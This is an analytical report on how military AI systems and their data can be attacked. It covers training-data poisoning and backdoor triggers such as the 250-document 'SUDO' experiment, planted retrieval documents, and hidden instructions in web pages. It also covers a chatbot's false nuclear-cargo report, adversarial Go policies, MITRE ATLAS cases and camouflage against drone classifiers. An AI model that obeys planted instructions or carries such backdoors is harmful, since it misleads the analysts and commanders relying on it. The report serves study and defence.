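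Suppose a commander wants to know what a foreign cargo ship is carrying. Satellites and coastal radar report its position. Signals intelligence supplies intercepted messages between the ship and its owner, and open sources supply its registration, past port calls, photographs and news stories. Software has to match the records that concern the same ship, despite misspelt names and missing dates. A language model then summarises the matched records, an analyst checks the summary, and the commander receives a report.

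An opponent can tamper with any of these sources, including classified ones such as intercepted messages, which the opponent wrote. Deceiving a radar usually requires equipment within the radar's view, and false radio traffic has to come from plausible transmitters. A false web page, however, requires only a computer, and the opponent can publish it years before a conflict.

Armed forces accept this exposure because more data usually makes the systems more useful, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The head of Rhombus Power, which sells predictions of what adversaries will do, told Fortune (2024) that its system draws on more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, all of them open source. Checking each stream for ten minutes would take one person about 21 working weeks.

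Chinese companies use open data to watch American forces. One claimed to have recorded more than 100,000 military-related movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that such companies may overstate their abilities, and pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had surprised Beijing. If the companies' customers rely on this data, the United States has a reason to falsify it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises the argument of three CSET researchers, who expect armed forces to be tempted to flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial suppliers of satellite images.

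Software that counts sources can give a single lie too much weight. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. Suppose also that a web report of such a cargo is ten times as likely to appear if the ship is carrying them as if it is not. One report multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability to about 9%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise it to 91%. But if all three pages repeat one story, they should count as one report, and the probability should be 9%. If the analyst knows that the opponent planted the story, the probability should stay at 1%. A system that treats the pages as independent would give 91% in both cases, so it needs to record where each page got its information.

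### Poisoned training, planted documents and hidden instructions

INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, points out that propaganda works only on people who see it, whereas poisoned data can affect users who never see the original. Poisoned training data and a document planted for later retrieval need different repairs because the false material is in different places. An instruction hidden in a text is different again, because it is meant to control what the model does rather than give it false facts.

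| Method | What the attacker supplies | What has to go right | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Text that a developer collects for training | The effect survives the rest of the training | Retrain the model or train it further on clean data |
| Planting a document | A false page, record or report | The system retrieves it for the relevant question | Delete the document |
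| Hiding an instruction | A command inside something the model reads | The model obeys the command | Remove the text or restrict what the model can do |

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reporting what they describe as the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training, or pretraining. They tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. The study's largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the average length of the study's poisoned documents, 0.1% of that text would be about 155,000 documents.

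The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

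Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They tested this on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, by measuring perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

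With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. One plausible reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

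Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one test, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers, so that the model would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

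### What an attacker could do with a poisoned model

Making a model produce gibberish has limited military use. It could disrupt a decision-support system, but the users would notice at once. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into something the system reads. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website, so that a poisoned model becomes unusable whenever it retrieves that page. An army could similarly put the trigger in messages it expects an enemy to intercept.

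A deceptive backdoor, such as one that made the model omit a certain class of ship from its summaries, would be more useful. This behaviour is more complex than producing gibberish, and Anthropic warns that it is unclear whether the 250-document result extends to more complex behaviours or to larger models. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes a hypothetical attack on another kind of model, in which contaminated terrain data makes a surveillance classifier misread a battlefield. DARPA's example for SABER similarly involves a poisoned database.

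The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, so needing fewer documents does not remove the main obstacle. Developers also filter the data they collect, and hundreds of tokens of random text should be easier to detect than fluent but false text. However, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

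The attack must also still work after post-training, the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In their German-language test, the attack slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean text.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that did survive post-training on clean data. The researchers poisoned the pretraining of models meant to act as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. A trigger still produced the attacker's chosen output in post-trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a much larger dose than in the 2025 study. If the 4-billion-weight model had learned from 20 tokens per weight, the poison would be 80 million tokens, about 190 times as many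 as in 250 of the 2025 study's poisoned documents. One of the two designs for the poisoned documents left a much weaker backdoor than the other.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this backdoor. The 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when clean, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. The trigger also had little effect straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger would later work, so even a buyer who tested the trigger at that stage could have passed the model as safe.

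Clean training can remove a backdoor in other circumstances. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. But further training on clean preference data, which shows the model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes. The two studies do not contradict each other, because this attacker poisoned fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A defence ministry that adapts a commercial model should not assume that its own clean data will remove whatever the model learned earlier.

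### Planted documents

Many systems give a language model access to documents that it never saw in training. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a store of documents and adds the few that match best to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. An attacker who plants a false document in the store can mislead the analyst even if the model is unaltered and summarises the document accurately.

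The attacker only has to compete with the documents on one subject, not with the whole store. Suppose a store holds ten million documents, four of them mention a certain cargo ship, and the software selects the five best matches for a question about it. An attacker who plants three pages written to match the question closely could take three of the five places. Three planted pages about a famous aircraft carrier would compete with thousands of others. This kind of deception is therefore easier when the subject is a small ship, a minor company or a remote airfield, and intelligence services often have to ask about such subjects.

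An analyst can detect deception by comparing the sources in a decision-support system, if the system keeps them separate. If a planted page places a ship in one port and radar tracks it to another, the analyst can see the conflict. But the system depends much more on text for questions about cargo, ownership or intentions. Radar cannot show what is inside a container, for example.

### Hidden instructions

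A language model receives its user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the documents as material to read, not obey, but the model has learned to follow instructions and may follow one it finds in them. An attacker could add a line to a web page instructing any AI system that reads it to describe a ship as harmless. People may not see the line if it is the same colour as the background.

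An opponent writing a web page for a foreign intelligence system would not know what the user would ask. The attackers in the experiments by Ling and colleagues did not know the user's question either, but still succeeded with written instructions in view of a camera. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested, which suggests that filters alone will not solve the problem. However, their attackers could try repeatedly, whereas an opponent who plants a page for a secret system gets no reply and may not learn whether the system read it.

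The damage depends on what the model can do. If it only writes summaries, an instruction it follows produces one bad summary, which an analyst can check against the documents. If it can also send messages, alter records or assign a drone to watch a ship, the instruction may take effect before anyone reads the answer. Requiring a person to approve such actions limits the damage, provided the person sees the source documents and not just the model's summary.

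### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report, which circulated across the US military, stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, was the first account of the incident. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an enemy caused the error, but the case shows how widely a false answer can spread and how close it can come to being acted on.

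Four people told CNN that preparations to intercept the ship were well advanced, according to Ynetnews. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared it with a chatbot. The analyst had entered information about the ship's manifest, the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the analyst had used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. The format probably made matters worse, because officers were used to treating such reports as reliable.

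The accounts differ on how open sources entered the analysis. According to Ynetnews, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both. The difference matters to anyone who might want to cause such an error deliberately, because a planted page would only have to match the search if the chatbot did the searching, but would also have to convince the analyst if the analyst chose the material.

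AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Homeland Security News Wire states that the supposed nuclear components were bound for Iran, which may be an assumption. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The later articles all rely on CNN and its anonymous sources, so they add little evidence that the incident happened as described.

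Investigators could learn more by checking whether the claim about nuclear components appeared in any text the chatbot had processed. If it did, they would need to find out who wrote it and why. Otherwise, the chatbot probably generated the claim itself, an error known as a hallucination. They could check this only if the system had kept a record of its sources.

The case is evidence that analysts and the officers they advise can accept a false answer from a system even when the stakes are very high, but it does not show how often this happens. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no rate. There are many chances for error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service,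 entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports.

Human review stopped the operation, but only after several people had handled the report. Officials told CNN that the military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for using AI, and that pressure to work faster may increase mistakes. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems can contribute to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control. Its recommendations include making people accountable for these systems and training the officers who use them.

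### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Some military software chooses actions, such as a manoeuvre in a simulated air battle or the enemy's next move in a war game. The clearest evidence that such programs can have hidden weaknesses comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play better than any human.

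Researchers usually train such an attacker by having it play repeatedly against an unchanging victim and rewarding it for every win. The attacker learns whatever beats this one victim, whether or not it is good play. Wang and colleagues report that their attackers won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

A superhuman program can have such a weakness because of how it learns. Go programs like KataGo improve mainly by playing against themselves, so they train on many positions that arise between strong players and few that arise only from strange play. Even a program that beats strong players may therefore misjudge these rarer positions when an opponent steers the game into them.

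The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. The core weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had undergone adversarial training against the attack.

### War games and air combat

Go suits an attacker unusually well because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and losing a practice game does no harm. An air force looking for a similar weakness in an enemy's air-combat program could not fly thousands of practice fights against it. It could train a substitute in its own simulator, learn to beat that, and hope the same tactics worked on the enemy's program, as the Go attack did on other Go programs. But Go programs all learn the same game, while two air forces' programs would learn with different aircraft, weapons and sensors, so a manoeuvre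 that beat the substitute might fail against the real program and get a pilot killed.

The danger is more serious because people could learn the Go attack. If an air-combat program had a similar weakness, pilots who survived a few encounters might discover it by accident and describe it to others, as they do with a human enemy's habits. The owner could update the program, but the experience with KataGo suggests that training against the reported manoeuvre might leave it vulnerable to related ones.

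Programs that judge an opponent's intentions can also be deceived, though more slowly. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero* describes software that advises coastguard commanders on whether another vessel is passing through, fishing or deliberately harassing them. A crew that wanted to get close could learn to imitate a fishing boat. The reported fall to zero is hard to interpret without the number of simulated encounters. If the true rate of weapons use were still 0.3%, a set of 1,000 encounters would include no cases about one time in 20.

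War games could mislead a planning staff without any action by an enemy. Suppose a staff tests 1,000 plans against a program that plays the enemy. Five plans win because they are good, and ten win because they provoke a blunder that no human commander would make. Two-thirds of the winning plans would then be useless in war, and the staff could not tell which ones from the results alone. Using a search program to find winning plans would make this worse, because it would look for anything that beats the simulated enemy, as the attackers trained against KataGo did with that program. The staff could catch many of the useless plans by replaying the winners against experienced officers before relying on any of them.

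## Reports from deployed systems: MITRE ATLAS and the war in Ukraine

Experiments can show that a model is vulnerable, but not whether anyone attacks such models in practice. MITRE, the non-profit that supplied data for GARD, runs the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (ATLAS), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Nearly all its recent cases are civilian. The military evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, in photographs, interviews and soldiers' accounts.

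### How ATLAS is arranged

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of hackers' methods. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as logging in with a stolen password. A case study lists the steps of one attack in order, with a tactic and a technique for each.

The July 2026 ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance and exfiltration (getting stolen data out of a network). The other two are specific to AI. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model, poisoning the target model or building adversarial examples. "AI Model Access" covers levels of access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its sensors collect data. By that definition, an army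 has some access to the model in any enemy drone that films its vehicles.

MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 13 case studies, and the total had reached 33 by September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The July 2026 file contains at least 67, since its cases are numbered from zero and run to at least 66. The May 2026 release from MITRE (2026) has 101 techniques, while EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, gives 170, probably because it includes sub-techniques.

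The number of cases doubled in ten months, but the number of attacks may not have. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a simpler way to submit cases, a switch to monthly releases and a deliberate expansion into language models and AI agents, any of which would add cases even if attacks had not increased.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence that it works. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means a red team has used it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. A "Realized" technique need not be harmful by itself; one example is collecting models and data that are already public.

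### A red-team attack step by step

PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS cases, lists the steps of an exercise in which a red team set out to disrupt a service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

| Tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the target model |
| Initial Access | Entered the network with a valid account |
| Collection | Found the model file and its training data |
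| Exfiltration | Copied the model and data out of the network |
| AI Attack Staging | Used the copy to build adversarial examples offline |
| AI Model Access | Reached the working model through an exposed interface |
| AI Attack Staging | Checked the examples against the working model |

The first four rows describe ordinary espionage, which gave the team white-box knowledge. An army that captured a drone might gain the same knowledge, but it might have to use its adversarial examples in battle without first testing them against the enemy's current model.

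An exercise by MITRE's red team was closer to military deception. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the team trained a model to stand in for a commercial face-identification service. It then used expectation over transformation to design a physical pattern that made the service identify a face as someone else's. But the team had a valid account with the service.

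### Who supplies the cases and who checks them

Anyone can report an incident to MITRE through a public website. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase of ATLAS. Five are banks, several sell security products, and none is an armed force. Security companies also carried out many of the exercises, typically on commercial products such as chatbots and coding assistants.

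Some contributors have a commercial interest in the attacks they report. Mitchell's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that iProov, which makes software for checking identity by face, supplied a case in which its red team used face-swapping tools to get past a rival kind of check in a test environment. According to InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025), iProov used the case's publication to urge customers to choose suppliers tested against a particular European standard. iProov had a reason to publicise this weakness over others, and the case's ATLAS record lists no references for checking the account, though the attack may work exactly as described.

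Most other recent records do link to an original report. MITRE's published checks concern a record's format. *ATLAS Data* includes schemas, which specify the fields a file must contain. Software can use them to catch a missing date, but not an exaggerated result. MITRE does not appear to have published a procedure for checking whether a submitted account is true. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a research partnership that MITRE runs, planned to create vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce.

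MITRE adds a method to ATT&CK only if there is evidence that real adversaries use it. ATLAS also accepts methods that have worked only in a laboratory or a red-team exercise. This makes ATLAS more useful as a warning, since defenders can prepare for a method before criminals adopt it, but readers cannot treat its total number of cases as the number of attacks.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

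MITRE labels 11 of the 40 cases numbered 27 to 66 as incidents, and the other 29 are demonstrations by researchers. None of the 40 is an attack on a military AI system, and none involves paint, a patch or a decoy in front of a camera or radar.

The case with the closest military connection is LAMEHUG, malware that targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector. Ukrainian authorities reported it in July 2025 and attributed it to the Russian state-backed group APT28. The malware used a language model to write commands for stealing files from infected computers, but the attack did not involve the victims' own AI.

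Most of the other incidents also did not involve deceiving a model. Thieves used stolen credentials to run language models at the owners' expense, and others hid malware in downloadable model files. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on outputs from its model Claude. The alleged extraction was large in scale, but it targeted a service that sells answers to the public.

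Three of the 11 incidents involved an attempt to make a model misjudge its input, or the sale of a tool for doing so. The first is the case Vassilev and colleagues recount, in which fraudulent web pages used cropped and blurred pictures. According to MITRE's record, the altered logos got past the classifier that looked for imitation brands, but other components of the same system flagged the pages. In the second, malware contained text instructing any AI scanner to report that it had found nothing, but this did not work on the models tested by the researchers who discovered it. The third concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for defeating face checks with generated video. MITRE's record describes how a buyer could use the tool but does not document a completed fraud.

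In an older case, such deception succeeded on a large scale. Fraudsters fed generated video to a tax authority's face-recognition service through a virtual camera, software that replaces the picture from a phone's real camera. According to PromptRiskDB, the service accepted the video, and the fraudsters entered the tax system as the people they were impersonating and sent invoices to supposed clients. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at more than $77 million. The false identification led directly to theft because the system let people in without any further check.

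### Confidential incident reports

Victims often prefer not to publish their failures, so in September 2024 MITRE opened a confidential scheme called AI Incident Sharing. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) compares it with existing arrangements for software flaws and aviation safety. A report can cover the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. The scheme uses STIX, a standard format that lets security software exchange such reports. MITRE removes identifying details and sends the data to a group of trusted contributors. Organisations that submit a report are considered for membership of that group, according to SecurityWeek, which gives them an added incentive to take part.

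The scheme might show its members, but no one else, how common real attacks are. An armed force could hardly use it to report a failed targeting system, because banks and software companies would learn from even an anonymous report that some military model had a particular weakness. Cunningham and Dotter also mention the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which is public and meant for analysing major incidents soon after they happen.

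Even a complete list of incidents would include attacks on AI systems in which nobody deceived a model. Colter and colleagues highlight one such attack, ShadowRay, in which attackers spent seven months exploiting Ray, a program for running AI work across many computers. They stole data and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion in hijacked computing. Security scans had missed the hole because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or an intended feature.

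### Striped trucks

One ATLAS technique, "Physical Countermeasures", fits battlefield disguise. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry lists it as "Demonstrated" and cites the MITRE face exercise. Evidence that soldiers attempt something similar comes from journalists.

In 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes. Business Standard identifies them as Ural and KAMAZ models, with stripes on the body, wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then using drones against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL. The drones included the American-made Hornet, which is made of polystyrene and reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator reportedly chooses an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it without further guidance.

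The stripes resemble the dazzle paint that Allied navies put on ships from 1917. Dazzle paint was meant to make a submarine commander misjudge the speed and direction of a ship he could still see, whereas the stripes on the trucks are supposed to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

Two specialists explained to RFE/RL how this could work. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from a detector's training images would affect its performance. If those images show green trucks, some with the "Z" that Russian forces paint on their vehicles, stripes remove some of the features the detector relies on. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, called the striped trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they do not look like the training images. The detector's confidence may then fall below the threshold for reporting a target.

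These stripes are cruder than the laboratory attacks. Making them doesn't require computing a gradient or knowing which model the drone carries, and nothing suggests that anyone calculated the pattern. Crude patterns can still have some effect, since even Woo and Lee's random patterns lowered a detector's score. Broad stripes over a whole truck also remain visible from farther away than the fine detail of the printed patches in RAND's Jeep trial.

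De Cubber also pointed out that developers deliberately keep military detectors narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. The roads in question carry both civilian and military traffic, so this caution makes disguise easier. Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to an ordinary army truck, but only 0.4 to a striped army truck and 0.4 to a civilian lorry. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses the striped truck. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would detect the truck but also flag every civilian lorry on the road.

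### The case against stripes

Business Standard relays three objections from analysts quoted by The War Zone, a defence news site. One is that many drones also carry thermal cameras, and paint may barely change a truck's thermal image because the engine stays hot regardless. Black stripes do warm up more than white ones in sunlight, an effect that *CDUPatch* exploited, but there is no sign that the Russian painters planned for this. The objection does not apply to drones that have only a daylight camera.

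Retraining is a more general remedy. Humphreys expected any one paint design to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. RAND's radar experiment supports his expectation for a pattern that stays the same, since retraining almost cancelled the effect of reflectors on vehicles. The length of each cycle depends partly on how quickly Ukraine can collect the images. Developers could save time by digitally painting stripes on images they already have.

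Retraining a detector on the striped trucks could make them easier to identify as military than if they were green. Green paint is a poor sign of a military vehicle on a shared road because some civilian lorries are green too, but hardly any have zebra stripes. The stripes would therefore help the detector separate soldiers from civilians, a distinction that De Cubber says developers worry about. The Russians could avoid this by giving each truck a different pattern, though a detector might still learn that bold black and white paint is suspicious.

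The third objection is that people can spot the stripes easily, especially in open country. This matters most when an operator is watching the video, because the operator can select the truck even if the classifier doesn't recognise it. The stripes' high contrast may even help the drone's software track the truck during the dive. But an operator supervising several drones relies on the software to flag which video to watch, and may miss a striped truck that the software does not flag.

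The stripes might therefore help Russia even if they never save a truck that an operator is watching. Suppose one operator can supervise six drones with reliable alerts but only two without them. If the stripes made the alerts unreliable, Ukraine would need three times as many operators to search the same roads. Photographs of burnt or surviving trucks would not show this burden.

### Ukraine's reply, and evidence of effect

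A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he would not discuss specifics. He also said that a human always authorises a strike, although some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and attack targets on its own. If they are right, stripes would matter more, because no operator would be there to notice them.

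His answer is good evidence that the Ukrainians know about the camouflage, but it does little to establish whether the stripes work, because a Ukrainian official would have reason to say much the same thing either way.

Later photographs show a Russian truck in a swirling black and white design. RFE/RL suggests that the patterns may already be evolving, as Humphreys predicted. The Russians might equally have changed the design because the stripes never worked, or another unit may have painted its truck differently. No published measurement seems to show that either design reduced losses.

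Such a measurement would be difficult even with access to both armies' records. If drones hit 10% of plain trucks in a month and 7% of striped ones, an analyst would need records of about 1,350 trucks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The trucks would also have to be similar in other respects. A unit that paints its trucks may also fit them with jammers or drive at night, and either could explain a lower loss rate. Neither side publishes its losses by cause, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

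### Tyres on aircraft

In 2023, images emerged of valuable Russian aircraft with car tyres laid across their wings, which baffled observers at the time, according to RFE/RL. In a discussion of AI targeting in 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of concealment. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

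Moore's remark is more credible than most outside comment because her job gave her access to military work on computer vision. But she spoke of models in general and gave no failure rate. Her remark also doesn't establish why the Russians used tyres, which might also have been a crude shield against small drones. Since she used the word "unclassified", she may have known of other examples that she could not discuss.

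Tyres are better suited to disguising a parked aircraft than paint is to disguising a truck. The ground crew can rearrange them at will because the aircraft does not move, and they break up the wing's outline at a scale visible to a distant camera. RFE/RL notes that they might confuse a long-range missile programmed to recognise aircraft on its own. They would help less against a missile sent to coordinates taken from satellite pictures, because it would not need to recognise anything.

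Russia has also tried the opposite deception, painting outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline might mislead a person or a model interpreting a picture taken from directly overhead, but it has no height and would give a radar little to detect.

### A false radio call near Pokrovsk

In October 2026, War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, published an account by a man who had served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. On the night of 5 January 2025, his side did not know whether it still held a trench in the nearby village of Kotlyne, which its men were due to occupy the next day. He knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

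Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. He concluded that the Russians had heard the call and sent the men holding the position to check it, which showed his side who was there. This is one event, and the soldiers might have come out for another reason, but the timing makes his explanation the most likely. He writes that in later fighting the same method drew attention away from places where survivors were being evacuated.

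He wants armies to deceive the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander. At Kotlyne he saw people react to a false call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that outsiders cannot observe what classifiers decide, and that some targeting is not automated.

He also discloses that he started a company, Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units. This bears on his conclusion that armies need large numbers of cheap devices, similar to his company's, to imitate radio and thermal signatures. It does not make the account of Kotlyne less credible. He acknowledges that no documentation shows such devices in use at about the price of a small attack drone.

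### When a decoy is worth its price

His strongest evidence on cost comes from the air war. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones along with its armed ones. These decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes a small foam or wooden drone look like an armed one. According to media reports he cites, decoys made up half of the swarms, and each costs less than $10,000. If Ukraine fired one $500,000 missile at each of 50 decoys, it would spend $25 million to destroy equipment worth less than $500,000.

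Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so fifty cost $125,000, which may be less than the decoys cost. The decoys are also doubtful evidence about AI, because a strong radar echo deceives a human operator as readily as it does a classifier.

Ground decoys have to be cheaper still. According to the account, a basic attack drone costs $400 without its explosive or special sensor, and a high-quality inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000. Even the cheapest of these inflatables would have to use up 25 such drones to match its own price. A decoy that used up fewer could still be worthwhile if it saved a real vehicle or drew drones away from an attack. He also expects any advantage over a classifier to be brief, because the enemy can add confirmed decoys to the classifier's training data.

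His account of a larger operation, Vivaldi, is similarly limited as evidence. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook Nove, and its commander called deception a key factor. A special unit of the corps used false signatures to mislead the Russians about the battlefield. The corps also struck Russian jammers and drone pilots, and says it helped suppress around 20,000 drones by electronic warfare. These claims come from the corps itself, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of the deception from that of the strikes and jamming, or identify a model that was deceived.

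### What gets reported

Striped trucks and tyre-covered bombers made the news because they look strange to people. Photographers would notice nothing unusual about a unit that hid its trucks among civilian lorries or changed the hours at which it drove. Strike footage can show that the paint failed to save a particular truck, but it leaves out trucks that no drone detected. A count of striped trucks in this footage would therefore understate how well the paint worked if it worked by preventing detection.

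ATLAS has a different bias, towards products that researchers can buy, test and write about. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot company and try to mislead its model. A researcher who tried this on an air-defence system would risk prison, and an army that suffered such an attack would classify the details. The absence of military targets from the 40 recent cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks on military systems are rare.

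An army that sees through an enemy's deception also has a reason to stay silent about it. If Ukraine's drones can now recognise the stripes, Ukraine gains by letting the Russians keep painting them.

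## Escalation and the laws of war: expert exercises and legal analysis

A state that goes beyond hiding trucks from drones and deceives an enemy's warning system may provoke an attack it never expected. There seems to be no public case of a state causing a crisis by deceiving another state's AI, so research on this danger relies on interviews, workshops and invented scenarios. Lawyers have a similar difficulty because they must apply treaties written long before armies used machine learning.

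### The Atlantic Council's study for NATO

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova 2026) reports on a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it. The project began with a search of public documents and interviews with experts about how an enemy might attack military AI. Scholars and policy specialists then tested the resulting assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington. The project ended with written scenarios for the next decade. The study divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power, much as PLA Daily does, and adds the people who use it.

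The experts considered four hostile actions the most likely: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, confusing algorithms with misinformation that fits no pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only the misinformation clearly works by misleading a model. The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system and computing power the least, even though Kunertova counts undersea cables as part of computing power. They may expect an enemy to attack whatever it already knows how to reach, even if that is not the weakest part.

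Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation because it works fast and its users cannot easily see how it reaches an output. Commanders have always had to cope with lost sensors and false reports, so the first claim is convincing about the consequences of an attack. It is less convincing about methods, because a pattern on a roof can mislead a detector without any hacking.

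The workshop scenario described a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. Participants ranked seven possible responses. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, came next. Participants regarded economic sanctions as a medium-term tool. They considered a nuclear electromagnetic-pulse weapon, designed to disable electronics, the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

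Kunertova describes this as a ranking by escalatory potential, but how quickly each option works must have affected it too. Sanctions are no more provocative than missiles, and participants set them aside because they work slowly. The list makes more sense as the order in which participants would act than as a scale of danger.

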